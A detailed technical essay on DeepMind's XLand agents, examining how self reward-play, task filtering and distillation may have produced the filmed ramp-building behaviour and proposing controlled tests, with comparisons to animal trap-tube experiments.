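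Stooke and colleagues found one task in their test set that nobody could solve because a very rare physics bug had put the goal object outside the reachable region. The bug matters because they call it "impossible" for a training task to start with the goal out of reach. One case is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but if the bug affected about one world in 1,678, it would have affected two or three of the 4,000 worlds that a final-generation agent played in. Each of those worlds was used for 850 tasks on average.

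Most such tasks would have had no effect on the agent. Before accepting a task for training, the program ran ten trial episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acted randomly, and it discarded the task unless the agent did better in enough of them. The number required changed during training and could be all ten or just one. A task with an unreachable goal would normally fail this check, unless the goal had another option that the agent could satisfy. However, a task might have passed if the agent had found some way up to the object, and those few cases are the ones that matter to an auditor.

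### Could an object become unreachable during an episode?

The researchers claim specifically that the "initial lack of accessibility" could not occur in training. The word "initial" limits the claim considerably, because the generator sets where things are only at the first step. For the remaining 899 steps, their positions depend on the players and the physics.

A goal object might end up out of reach in several ways. An agent or a co-player could throw it onto a plateau outside the playable area, by accident or to keep it from an opponent. The first two generations of training also rewarded agents for making a goal false again, which gave them another reason to throw objects. An agent whose goal was to be near a purple pyramid could earn this reward by throwing the pyramid away. If the pyramid landed on a ledge, the agent would then have had a reason to climb up after it.

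A player with the tagging gadget can solve the problem without climbing, provided it can hit the object, because a tagged object returns to its starting place in the playable area. A player with the freeze gadget would have to pull the object down with its beam, dislodge it with another object, or climb. So if training ever rewarded improvised climbing for this reason, it would mainly have rewarded players with the freeze gadget, which the agent used in the ramp test.

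Climbing might have increased an agent's reward even if nothing ever became unreachable, because arriving sooner means more steps of reward. If the walk to the nearest ramp and back along the upper floor takes 60 steps, and pushing a slab against the ledge and climbing it takes 20, using the slab gives the agent 40 more steps of reward before discounting. The rule that every object must start within reach guarantees only that a normal route exists, and that route may be long.

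These possibilities are inferences from the rules and don't show that the agents practised climbing on loose objects. Slabs are awkward to place, a freeze lasts only five seconds, and in most worlds a fixed ramp was probably easier. Stooke and colleagues don't report how often goal objects left the playable area during training, or how often an agent reached a higher floor without using a ramp.

Training records could show whether agents had already been rewarded for using slabs to climb. The researchers already represent each landscape as a graph, which links two neighbouring tiles if a player can walk, drop or take a fixed ramp from one to the other. If an agent moves up between two tiles without a link, something other than the landscape must have helped it. A program could count these moves in every episode and record whether the agent had just handled a slab and whether reward followed.

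The count should cover all the episodes, since a sample can miss rare events. If a tester examined a million episodes and found no such climb, the true rate could still be about three in a million at the usual 95% confidence level, or more than 600 climbs in 220 million episodes. The count should also cover the earlier generations of agents. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, so the last agent could have inherited a way of climbing that it never had to discover in its own 3.4 million tasks.

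## Training an agent to change its surroundings

For the first two of the five generations in this line of XLand agents, Stooke and colleagues rewarded the agent for making its goal true and then for making it false, a method they call self reward-play. This is the part of training most likely to have produced the behaviour at the start of the ramp test, when the agent threw objects around with no apparent solution. But the last three generations trained on ordinary reward, so the habit would also have had to persist through that training.

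### Self reward-play

Self reward-play uses the absolute change in the ordinary 0-or-1 reward, r_t, from one step to the next, and sets the discount to zero whenever there is a change:

$$r_t^{\text{srp}} = |r_t - r_{t-1}|, \qquad \gamma_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r_t^{\text{srp}} > 0 \\ 0.99 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the goal is for a purple pyramid to be near a yellow sphere. One agent puts the two together at step 3 and leaves them there. Another also puts them together at step 3, but pulls them apart at step 5 and puts them back together at step 7.

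| Behaviour | Ordinary reward, steps 1 to 7 | Total | Self reward-play, steps 1 to 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the objects together | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Keeps changing things | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 |

The totals leave out discounting, but a discount of zero means that only the next change counts towards the agent's return. At step 1, the change at step 3 is worth 0.99², or about 0.98, and the changes at steps 5 and 7 are worth nothing yet. The next change loses value with every step of delay, so the agent does best to make it quickly, however hard that makes the following one. Throwing the pyramid across the room is worth as much as setting it down a little further away, provided that it takes no longer.

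Ordinary reward discourages this kind of interference because the policy doesn't receive its reward as an input. Suppose that, from what the agent has observed, its goal has an 80% chance of already being true. An action certain to switch the goal from true to false, or from false to true, cuts the chance of reward at the next step from 80% to 20%. Under self reward-play, the same action earns a reward of 1 whether or not the goal was already true. Stooke and colleagues found that agents trained this way got some reward in far more tasks after the same amount of training, although they didn't learn to keep a goal true.

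Self reward-play does not always require an agent to handle objects. If its goal is to be near a pyramid, it can earn the reward by stepping back and forth across the one-metre limit. But 36 of the 54 "near" conditions concern two objects, and an agent can usually change those only by moving one of them. The same is true of goals about which floor an object is on. Moving things around was therefore a good way to earn reward across many games, and the agent could start doing it before it had worked out what state the world was in.

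In the ramp test the pyramid was out of reach, so the agent had no reward to lose by throwing objects. Ordinary reward would not have discouraged throwing there, but it wouldn't have encouraged it either unless throwing helped the agent reach the pyramid. If self reward-play contributed, it did so by making object handling a common response in earlier training.

### Choosing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard

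The generator proposes far more tasks than an agent can learn from. Dynamic task generation is the filter that picks among them according to how well the agent is doing at that moment. It uses the ten trial episodes by the agent and the ten by a random player that the previous section mentioned. If R is the agent's score in an episode, from 0 to 900, and R_rand is the random player's, a task has to pass three tests:

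$$\Pr[R > m_s] < m_{\text{solved}} \qquad \text{(the agent rarely scores high)}$$

$$\Pr[R > R_{\text{rand}} + m_{>}] > m_{>\text{cont}} \qquad \text{(the agent usually beats the random player)}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{rand}}] < m_{\text{cont}} \qquad \text{(the random player scores low on average)}$$

The m's are adjustable thresholds. Stooke and colleagues give example values of 450 and 0.1 for the high-score test, 2 and 0.9 for the comparison with the random player, and 5 for the random player's average. With ten episodes each, these values require that the agent never score above 450 and always beat the random player by more than 2, and that the random player average less than 5. The table applies these values to three tasks with made-up scores.

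| Task: be near the pyramid | Agent's ten scores | Random player's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid beside the starting point | All above 850 | 400 | Reject: too easy for both |
| Pyramid behind several walls | Between 40 and 300 | 1 | Accept |
| Pyramid that a player can reach only by a lucky throw | Nine of 0, one of 200 | 0 | Reject: the agent beats the random player only once |

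Looser thresholds would admit the lucky-throw task. Stooke and colleagues initially set the share of episodes in which the agent must beat the random player at 0, so one success in ten episodes was enough.

The filter may have encouraged persistence even without self reward-play. It removes tasks in which the agent already does very well, and tasks in which acting at random does just as well. In many of the remaining tasks, an agent that stood still after a failed search would have earned nothing, while one that kept trying things would sometimes have succeeded. From the third generation on, the accepted tasks also had stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, and more of the goal's conditions had to change before the agent earned any reward. This count includes conditions that an agent can change by walking somewhere, so its increase may not mean that the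 agents got more practice in rearranging the world.

### Populations and generations

A threshold that suits a beginner may hold back an experienced agent, so the thresholds also change during training. Stooke and colleagues used population-based training for this. They trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds and stream of tasks, and let the better ones replace the worse ones. After the first 500 million steps, the program checked for possible replacements every 100 million steps. In the first two generations, it compared agents by participation, the share of tasks in which an agent gets any reward. In later generations, an agent could replace another if it did at least as well at three points in the range of scores on the validation tasks and more than 1% better overall.

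The program then copied the better agent's network, thresholds and current training tasks over the other's. Each copied setting had a 50% chance of a small change, such as raising or lowering the learning rate by a factor of 1.2. Any habit that raised validation scores could spread through the population this way. Copying also makes it harder to check what an agent has practised, because its network may have spent its first 30 billion steps in one place in the population and the next 30 billion in another. A tester has to follow the network through each copy.

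The imitation that links one generation to the next, called distillation, worked differently. For its first 4 billion steps, a new agent paid a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from those of its teacher, the previous generation's best agent:

$$\ell_t = (1 - r_{t-1}) \cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_t\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The factor in front of it is 0 if the agent received reward at the previous step and 1 if it didn't. A new agent therefore copied its teacher while looking for reward, and was free to act differently once it had found some.

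This makes the self reward-play explanation more plausible. The third generation's teacher had learned entirely from self reward-play, and its pupils copied its behaviour in the kind of situation that the ramp test creates, since an agent with no way up gets no reward until it reaches the pyramid. Each later generation copied the one before in the same way. However, 4 billion steps are only 2% of the 200 billion that a final agent took, which left plenty of time for training on ordinary reward to remove a useless habit. If throwing objects around came from the first two generations, it probably survived because it sometimes led to reward, or because it did little harm when nothing else was working.

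According to DeepMind, the final generation's 3.4 million tasks drew on about 700,000 different games, and an agent played each task about 65 times on average. Stooke and colleagues report a speed of roughly 50,000 steps a second for each agent, so 200 billion steps take about 46 days.

### The goal-attention network

The agent's network keeps its memory of the episode separate from its goal. One part processes the images and the agent's sense of what it is holding, without any information about the goal. A goal-attention module then picks out what matters for the goal, once for the goal as a whole and once for each of its options, and estimates the value of pursuing each. If an option looks more valuable than the whole goal, the network shifts towards the internal state that goes with that option. The design rests on a simple fact about optimal play, which is that extra options can't make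 a goal harder:

$$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(g_i)$$

Here V* is the value of the best possible policy, g is the whole goal and g_i is one of its options. In one test, the agent was carrying a black pyramid to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Another option in its goal was to put the pyramid near a yellow sphere. The estimated value of that option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere.

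Switching between options cannot explain the ramp, because the goal in that test had only one option. Another part of the network, which learned during training to predict which of the goal's conditions were true at each moment, may have helped. An agent that tries things at random needs some way of telling when to stop. The part of the network that chooses actions doesn't receive the previous step's reward, which goes only to a value estimate used by the training algorithm. Yet Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, whether the agent was in a rewarding state. So the agent had the means to recognise success from what it saw. Trial and error within an episode requires this, but it doesn't show that the agent planned any of the trials.

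### What the scores and ablations measured

XLand tasks differ in how much reward they offer, so Stooke and colleagues divide each score by an estimate of the best possible score, based on agents they have already trained. A new agent that beats the estimate scores above 100%. They look at the whole range of results. A 10th-percentile score of 82%, for example, means the agent reached at least 82% of the estimate in nine out of ten cases.

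| Result on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The agent gained most of its breadth by the end of the self reward-play generations. Later generations mainly made its successes last longer. On the hand-written tasks, which include the tool-use tests, the final agent averaged 585 rewarded steps out of 900.

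Stooke and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove parts of a method to see how much each contributes. In the tests of early training, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing dynamic task generation, the zero discount and self reward-play in turn lowered participation significantly, and with all three removed, the agent learned nothing useful.

For later training, Stooke and colleagues used a set-up like the third generation's, ran it for 20 billion steps and compared 10th-percentile scores. Replacing population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Replacing the goal-attention network as well lowered it by about another 30%, and removing dynamic task generation lowered it by about 65%. If each loss applies to what the previous one left, about 20% of the original score remains (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.35).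 But they write that they removed task generation "whilst keeping other aspects constant", which could also mean that they removed it from the full method, leaving 35%. They tested the benefit of generations separately, by continuing to train the fourth generation alongside the fifth. The fifth did better even with equal training time.

None of these ablations measured ramp building or how often agents moved objects. DeepMind charts the final agents' score on a tool-use task at three points in training, but that comparison varies only the amount of training. The link between self reward-play and tool use is therefore an inference from how the reward works. Higher participation supports it only weakly, since an agent can take part in more tasks by exploring on foot.

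To test this directly, researchers could train two populations that differ only in whether their first two generations use self reward-play, continuing until both take part in equally many ordinary tasks. The researchers would then put both populations in worlds with no ramp and count how often the agents move objects and how often they get up to the goal. If the two populations did equally well, the habit would more likely have come from the ordinary tasks.

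### How current methods choose training levels

Researchers now usually call the automatic choice of training worlds "unsupervised environment design", and call each world a level. Methods differ mainly in how they score a level's usefulness. Many try to estimate regret, which *TRACED* (2025) defines as the gap between the best policy's expected reward on a level and the agent's own:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*) - U_\theta(\pi)$$

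Here θ is the level, π the agent's policy, π* the best policy and U the expected reward. Nobody knows the best policy in a complicated world, so the methods need a stand-in. PAIRED trains a second agent and uses the gap between the two agents' scores. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) stores levels and returns to those where results most exceeded the agent's value estimates. A simpler score is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and is 0 when it always or never succeeds. XLand's filter is similar to learnability, but it gives a yes-or-no result and compares the agent's success with a random player's.

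*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability because earlier work found that two common estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues keep regret as the aim but argue that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a new estimate that does better in their experiments. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends the approach to pairs of tasks and levels, much as XLand pairs games with worlds.

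The choice of score affects whether an agent would practise something like the missing ramp. Suppose a generator occasionally makes such a world. If the agent never reaches the goal, learnability is 0 and the level is dropped. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, learnability is 0.09 and the level may be worth repeating. True regret would be high in both cases because a solution exists, but estimated regret might not be.

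Methods that store and edit levels also make it harder to show that an obstacle was absent from training. A level that the generator makes once in 100,000 draws could be stored and replayed many times. ACCEL, which also makes small changes to stored levels, could add near-copies of it. According to *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), later methods reward diversity or novelty because selection may keep returning to similar environments. A claim that an obstacle had a negligible chance of appearing has to be based on the levels the agent actually played, after selection and editing.

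Recent comparisons also cast doubt on how much of XLand's gain came from adapting to the agent. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas compared fourteen ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. No method was among the best on every robot and set of levels, and random sampling over the full range was never among the best. But reducing random levels to a tenth of their difficulty often helped a lot. On fairly easy random terrain, it raised the Go1 robot's success rate from 34.9% to 61.6%. A curriculum that adjusted the difficulty according to the robot's success did only slightly better, at 62.3%.

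XLand's ablation compared the filter only with unfiltered sampling, so it can't separate the benefit of adapting to the agent from the benefit of leaving out hopeless tasks. The two robot curricula did differ on held-out types of terrain, where robots trained on the adaptive one succeeded 45.8% of the time and those trained on the easy one 38.6%. For three of the five robots, the best method on random levels was not the best on held-out terrain. These robots only walk, so the results are not direct evidence about tool use. But they do show that scores on tasks from the training generator are a poor guide to which training method will do best on different kinds of tasks, and XLand's ablations used such scores.

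A study of a different weakness may help explain why XLand benefited from starting new generations. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on generated physics tasks in the Kinetix simulator. Under PLR, the agents' network weights kept growing, and on the more complex tasks their value estimates distinguished good outcomes from bad ones less well. They then capped the weights and changed how the network predicts value. These changes improved results under PLR, ACCEL, a learnability method and random sampling, without changing the selection rules or the number of steps. When PLR training on the simplest tasks was extended from 2 to 5 billion steps, the ordinary agents' scores fell while those of the stabilised agents kept rising.

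XLand's fourth generation of agents may have had the same trouble when Stooke and colleagues kept training it, and starting with a fresh network may have helped the fifth. But the fifth generation also had a better teacher and an extra co-player to train against, and the published comparison doesn't separate these causes.

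## Running the test: a world with no ramp

Stooke and colleagues tested the trained agents zero-shot in hand-written worlds, because good scores on generated tasks can't show what an agent will do in a world that lacks something every training world had. In the best-known one, the goal object starts on a raised floor with no ramp leading up to it, a layout that the generator's placement rule should have kept out of training. Video shows the agents reaching the object, but they failed in other worlds that required similar behavior.

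### From the first throw to the pyramid

The agent's goal is to be near a purple pyramid on an upper floor. It first moves around a red block, which Stooke and colleagues interpret as a search for a ramp. Such a search would have made sense in training, where objects started somewhere a player could walk to. The agent then starts throwing objects. About five seconds into the episode, a slab lands partly on the upper floor, and the agent freezes it there. When both the slab and the pyramid are in view a moment later, the agent's value estimate rises quickly, and the agent walks up the slab to the pyramid.

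The agent had little time to spare. At 7.5 steps a second (900 steps in 120 seconds), the search and the throwing took about 37 steps, and the slab then stayed frozen for about 37 more. The agent seems to have reached the pyramid by about step 75, roughly when the freeze would have worn off. That left it up to 825 steps to collect reward. A slower agent would have had to freeze the slab again or start over.

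In other respects, this world allows for mistakes. A bad throw usually wastes only time, and if each round of searching and throwing takes five seconds, an episode has time for 24 rounds. An agent could therefore fail many times and still succeed, although the one in the published episode can't have made many throws in five seconds.

The evidence that the agent had arrived by ten seconds comes from its network's internal activity. Stooke and colleagues used a Kohonen network, a method that arranges patterns of activity on a disc of 900 points so that similar patterns are close together. They trained it on 180,000 moments from test episodes and marked the regions associated with particular conditions, such as the agent being in a rewarding state. Judging by eye, they found that the activity ten seconds into the ramp episode was very similar to the activity at the end of the option-switching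 test, in which the agent took a black pyramid to a yellow sphere. They call this pattern a "content" state.

### Other ways up

According to DeepMind's descriptions of its three clips from this world, one shows the agent manoeuvring past obstacles and two show it lifting a purple cube with its beam. The descriptions don't explain how lifting the cube helped.

An XLand world begins in the same state every time. Runs still differ because the agent draws each action at random from the probabilities its network computes, and small differences add up. The variety in the clips is good evidence that the agent wasn't replaying a fixed sequence of moves, as the better agent in Wenke and colleagues' grid world apparently was. It is weaker evidence that the agent could do the same with a different ledge or with the slabs in other places.

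The results video that Stooke and colleagues released with the paper has a 104-second segment called "Build Ramp". The segment is shorter than one full episode, so at normal speed it can show several successes only by cutting each one short. A viewer can't tell how many other episodes failed, but all the results in the video come from the same agent, so the researchers didn't pick a different agent for each task.

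DeepMind gives no figure to support its remark that such behaviour often looks accidental but recurs consistently. Three successful clips don't show how often the behaviour occurs unless we know how many episodes they came from.

### A rolling sphere and three cubes

Two other kinds of probe task help show what the agent does when it has no ready solution. In one kind, the stop-rolling tasks, the world is one big slope with a purple sphere on it. The agent earns reward whenever the sphere is off the bottom floor and the agent isn't holding it. One version has the freeze gadget, another has the tagging gadget, and a third has the tagging gadget and a gentler slope. The agent got at least some reward in all three.

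Stooke and colleagues compared the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations on this problem. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and let it drop, earning reward briefly as it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and tried to block its way down. It often pinned the sphere between its body and a wall, and then earned reward for the rest of the episode without moving.

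The researchers don't mention either agent freezing the sphere, although elsewhere they describe freezing as a way to stop one rolling. Pinning is better where it works, because a freeze soon wears off. Pinning shows that one generation can find a much better solution than the last to a problem neither had practised in that form. It isn't tool use in the sense used here, because the goal concerns the sphere itself and the agent uses no other object to control it.

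The other probe is a puzzle with three cubes in a big open room. The black and yellow cubes must each be near the purple cube but not near each other. A row with purple in the middle satisfies all three conditions. The agent began by bringing the cubes together. After about ten seconds it looked at the result, with yellow and black too close, and moved the cubes again. It repeated this until, about 50 seconds into the episode, it found an arrangement that worked, looked at it and stopped.

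Three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, one of which satisfies the goal. Stooke and colleagues point out that the share of physical arrangements that satisfy it is far smaller. Suppose the room is 20 metres square and the cubes are points dropped at random. Ignoring the edges of the room, the chance that both other cubes land within a metre of the purple one, but more than a metre from each other, is roughly

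$$\left(\frac{\pi \times 1^2}{20 \times 20}\right)^2 \times 0.41 \approx 0.000025$$

or one in 40,000. The factor of 0.41 is the chance that two random points within a metre of the purple cube are more than a metre apart. Almost all of the difficulty therefore lies in bringing the cubes together, which many training goals rewarded. After that, random shuffling would succeed about two times in five. Real cubes take up space and the agent doesn't place them at random, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that the agent could solve the puzzle without working out that purple belongs in the middle. The researchers themselves write that it "stumbles upon" the answer, and suggest that experimenting may be its fallback when it can't solve a task outright.

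It is harder to explain why the agent stopped. It had no reward signal, so it had to judge from what it saw. DeepMind says that agents stop when they recognise the correct state. Yet Stooke and colleagues report that, based on its internal activity and value estimate, the agent was "clearly not content" at that point. Either it recognised success in a way that these measures did not capture, or it stopped for some other reason. Either way, the measures were a poor guide to its behaviour, which is a reason not to rely heavily on them in the ramp episode.

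### Chasms and second ramps

Stooke and colleagues also describe hand-written tasks in which the agents never earned a reward. In one, the agents have to build a ramp to reach a goal object on the far side of a chasm. They fell in and couldn't get out. The researchers say this suggests that the agents assume they can't get trapped, which was true throughout training.

The chasm tests caution as well as tool use. An agent in the ramp world can keep trying after a bad throw, but here a single wrong step ends the attempt. An agent that was able to build the ramp but walked into the chasm first would score zero, the same as an agent that didn't know how to use the objects. A tester could tell the two apart by adding a way out of the chasm on the agent's side. If agents then climbed out and used an object to get across, the original failure was mostly due to a lack of caution.

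The agents also failed in worlds with several inaccessible floors, where they needed more than one ramp. The second ramp poses problems that the first doesn't. The agent needs another object on the middle floor and has to bring one up from below if none is there. It has also stepped off the slab it climbed, which will come loose once the freeze wears off. The agent gets no reward for reaching the middle floor, since the goal is still out of reach.

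These failures limit what one can claim from the filmed success, because an agent with a general ability to build ramps should sometimes manage two, given enough slabs and time. The researchers write only that the agent fails, not how far it got. If it regularly reached the middle floor and got stuck there, it could build one ramp but not a second, but if it never left the ground, it couldn't build even the first ramp in those worlds.

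### The results table and the filmed success

The paper's appendix lists all 42 hand-written tasks, with a tick if the agent ever earned any reward and a cross if it didn't. The agent failed two of the three tasks labelled as tool use and four of the other 39.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Any reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a higher floor where the target object is | No |
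| Tool Use Gap 1 | Reach an object despite a gap in the floor | Yes |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | The same, with a bigger gap | No |

These marks seem to conflict with the text in two places. The description of Climb 1 fits the filmed world, where the agent succeeded, but the task has a cross. The text also describes "gap tasks" as failures, but Gap 1 has a tick. The marks are the same in the preprint and in the copy on the website of Anuj Mahajan, one of the researchers, so this isn't an error in one copy.

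The filmed world may not be Climb 1. Its name in the results video, "Build Ramp", isn't on the list of 42 tasks. The three-cube puzzle isn't on the list either, although the paper describes it in detail, so the researchers clearly left out some of the hand-written worlds they used. If the filmed world is a different one, Climb 1 might be one of the worlds that need several ramps, though its description mentions only one higher floor. The account of the chasm would refer to Gap 2, and agents may have been able to cross the smaller gap or pull the object over it.

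Someone may also have swapped the marks for Climb 1 and Gap 1. Swapping them back would remove both conflicts. The paper contains other slips. For example, the main text gives 30,000 as the number of episodes used for the Kohonen network, while the appendix gives 3,000. At 60 moments per episode, only 3,000 matches the reported total of 180,000.

The agent may also be able to solve Climb 1 occasionally but have failed in every episode behind the table. If it succeeded in one episode out of ten on average, it would fail in all of ten episodes about 35% of the time, and in all of 30 episodes about 4% of the time. The table doesn't give the number of episodes, so a cross could mean that the agent rarely succeeds or that it never can.

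A chart in DeepMind's announcement doesn't settle the matter, because its "Tool use" task could be Gap 1, which has a tick. The chart gives scores for the task after 1, 38 and 152 billion steps. Stooke and colleagues present the paper's version as evidence of improvement on six hand-written tasks, so the agent presumably earned some reward in this one.

The accounts therefore conflict as written, but the cause may be a labelling error or two different worlds with similar descriptions. The conflict doesn't cast doubt on the filmed successes, since the agent could score zero in one set of episodes and succeed in another. Still, nobody should cite Climb 1 as a task the agent solved, or treat the "Tool use" score as a success rate for building ramps.

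### The missing count of attempts

Stooke and colleagues don't report how many times they ran the agent in the filmed world or how often it reached the pyramid. For hide and seek, by contrast, they saved 13 copies of the agent during training and ran all 169 pairings of seeker and hider in 1,000 different worlds each, for a total of 169,000 episodes. Running 1,000 episodes in the filmed world would have added less than 1% to that total and given a usable success rate.

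The table's ticks don't fill the gap, because an agent can earn one with a single rewarded step in 900. The fourth-generation agent that kept dropping the sphere would get the same tick as the fifth-generation agent that pinned it against the wall. A tester should fix the number of episodes in advance, keep a recording of each, and note the step at which reward began and how long it lasted. For each success, the tester should also note which object the agent climbed and when the agent froze it. Repeating one world many times measures only the effect of the agent's random choices, so some episodes should use a different ledge height or different starting positions for the slabs.

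Each test world also needs a twin with an ordinary ramp, because an agent that struggles with indirect routes might fail in a world with no ramp for that reason alone. In the hand-written tasks, the agent earned reward when it had to find a cube in a complex world, but never when it could see the cube and had no direct path to it. If it reaches the pyramid in the twin but not in the test world, the missing ramp is the likely cause. If it fails in both, we can't conclude anything about its use of tools.

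## Telling improvisation from luck and from a learned routine

If an agent reached the pyramid in 600 of 1,000 runs of the world without a ramp, that would show how often it succeeds but not why. The same success rate might come from an agent that throws things around blindly for two minutes, one with a set of habits for getting past obstacles, or one that works out what it needs before it touches the slab.

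### Luck, routine and plan

If the success was luck, the agent disturbed objects because nothing else had worked, and one happened to end up in a useful place. Stooke and colleagues consider something close to this, suggesting that the agent may have thrown objects to look for a ramp hidden underneath, or may simply have a habit of stirring up its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do.

If the success was a routine, the agent went through a chain of trained responses, each triggered by what it saw at that moment. It threw things when it saw no way up, froze anything that looked like a slope, and climbed when a slope led towards the goal. Training may have rewarded each response without ever producing the whole chain, and the agent needn't ever have foreseen its next step.

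If the agent planned its success, it represented the slab as a way up before throwing it, and threw it for that reason. Only planning would be full improvisation, although chaining old habits together for the first time in a new world is also more than repetition.

Luck, a learned routine and a plan differ mostly in how the agent should behave before the slab lands. If it succeeds by luck, it should throw whatever object is nearest, in any direction. If it follows a routine, it should climb quickly and reliably once a slope exists, but throw out of habit, whether or not the throw suits the ledge. If it plans, it should pick an object long enough to reach, aim it at the right ledge, and leave the object alone when it can't help. The explanations can also combine. The published account doesn't rule out that the throw in the filmed episode was luck and everything after it was routine.

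### How far throwing alone can get

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published the real ones for XLand. Suppose that one throw in 50 leaves a slab where the agent could freeze it and climb it, and that the agent makes 40 throws in an episode. If the throws are independent, the chance of at least one usable slope is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

where p is the chance that a single throw works and n is the number of throws. Throwing alone therefore gives a usable slope in about 55% of episodes. If the agent notices and climbs the slope in nine out of ten of those episodes, it reaches the pyramid about half the time, which would look a lot like skill on video.

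The chance that 40 random throws produce a slope depends heavily on p, the chance that a single throw is useful. It is below 8% if one throw in 500 is useful and above 98% if one in ten is. Nobody can guess p by looking at the world, and measuring it precisely takes many throws. If 20 out of 1,000 random throws are useful, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, so 40 throws could produce a slope in anywhere from 41% to 71% of episodes. It is simpler to run whole episodes with a random thrower and count the successes. This also avoids assuming that throws are independent, which they probably aren't. For example, a slab that lands out of reach can't be thrown again.

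The filmed success came quickly, but the speed of one episode can't rule out luck. At 40 throws in two minutes, the agent has time for only one or two in the first five seconds, and two throws include a useful one only about 4% of the time. But across 30 episodes, the chance that at least one starts this well is about 70%, so anyone who picked the best of 30 recordings would probably have a fast success to show. There is no evidence that DeepMind chose its clips this way.

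### Controls that separate the explanations

| Change to the test | Luck predicts | A routine predicts | A plan predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws in random directions | Same success rate | Lower rate only if the routine includes aiming | Lower rate |
| A slope already in place | The agent gets up only if it wanders onto the slope | It climbs at once | It climbs at once |
| Tagging gadget instead of freeze gadget | Same throws | Same throws | Fewer slabs thrown at the ledge, unless they stay put unaided |
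| Extra slabs too short to reach the ledge | No preference | A preference only if training favoured longer slabs | A preference for slabs that reach |

A good random-throwing control keeps as much of the trained agent's behaviour as possible. The tester records which objects the agent throws, when and how hard, and a script repeats the throws in shuffled directions. When a slab comes to rest in a usable position, the script hands control back to the agent. This removes the agent's aim but leaves its ability to recognise and climb a slope. If the agent does no better with its own throws, its aim probably isn't useful. If it does better, luck alone can't explain the result, but a learned routine still can, because some training goals rewarded getting objects onto particular floors.

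Testing an agent with a slope already in place shows how much of the problem lies in making one. If the agent climbs a ready-made slope in 95% of episodes but reaches the pyramid in only 50% when it has to make its own, it is good at recognising slopes but much worse at making them.

Taking away the freeze gadget will probably lower the success rate whichever explanation is right, since an unfrozen slab may slide. The number and direction of the throws are more informative, because an agent that foresees the slide has a reason to stop propping slabs against the ledge and one that throws from habit does not. The test is fair only if the agent can tell which gadget it has, so it should get a chance to use the gadget earlier in the episode.

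Useless decoys are the best test for a routine, but an agent could pass that test with a simple preference for long slabs learned in training. A stronger version varies the height of the ledge, so that the agent needs a long slab for a high ledge and a short slab for a low one, where a long slab would jam against the opposite wall. If the agent changes its choice to suit the height, in worlds where training never rewarded such a choice, its behavior is much harder to explain by habit.

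All these comparisons need enough episodes. Suppose the random thrower succeeds 55% of the time and the trained agent 66%. With 33 successes in 50 episodes, the agent's 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 78%, which includes the random thrower's rate. With 330 successes in 500 episodes, the interval narrows to 62% to 70% and excludes that rate. The interval applies only to this trained network in the tested worlds. To draw conclusions about the training method, the tester needs agents from several training runs.

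### The trap tube

Researchers who study animals have long faced the same problem. In the trap-tube task, food lies inside a transparent tube next to a small trap. The animal can use a stick to push the food from either end, but pushing from the wrong end sends it into the trap. Guessing gets the food about half the time, so researchers know what success rate to expect from luck alone.

Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys*, gave a tube with a trap to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. Over 140 trials each, three of the four performed at chance and showed no sign of taking the trap into account, even though they were competent tool users. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees*, found two chimpanzees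 that did far better than chance and chose the correct end before inserting the stick. A second experiment ruled out a simple distance rule, such as always pushing from the end further from the food.

A later control turns the tube over so that the trap no longer works. According to the summary by Wenke and colleagues, most chimpanzees, capuchins and New Caledonian crows that had learned the task kept avoiding the harmless trap, which suggests that they had learned to respond to how the trap looks. However, an animal can avoid a harmless trap and still get the food, so one that understood the trap might keep up the habit anyway. In a better design, avoiding anything that looks like a trap doesn't help the animal get the food. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving*, a study of pet dogs, used a tube with a working trap on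 one side and a trap on the other that looked the same but didn't work. The dogs had to tilt the tube towards one of them to get the food.

The XLand equivalent would be two ledges of the same height, with the pyramid on only one. An agent that habitually throws slabs at ledges would prop them against both. An agent that plans should prop them against the ledge with the pyramid, even when the other is closer and easier to hit.

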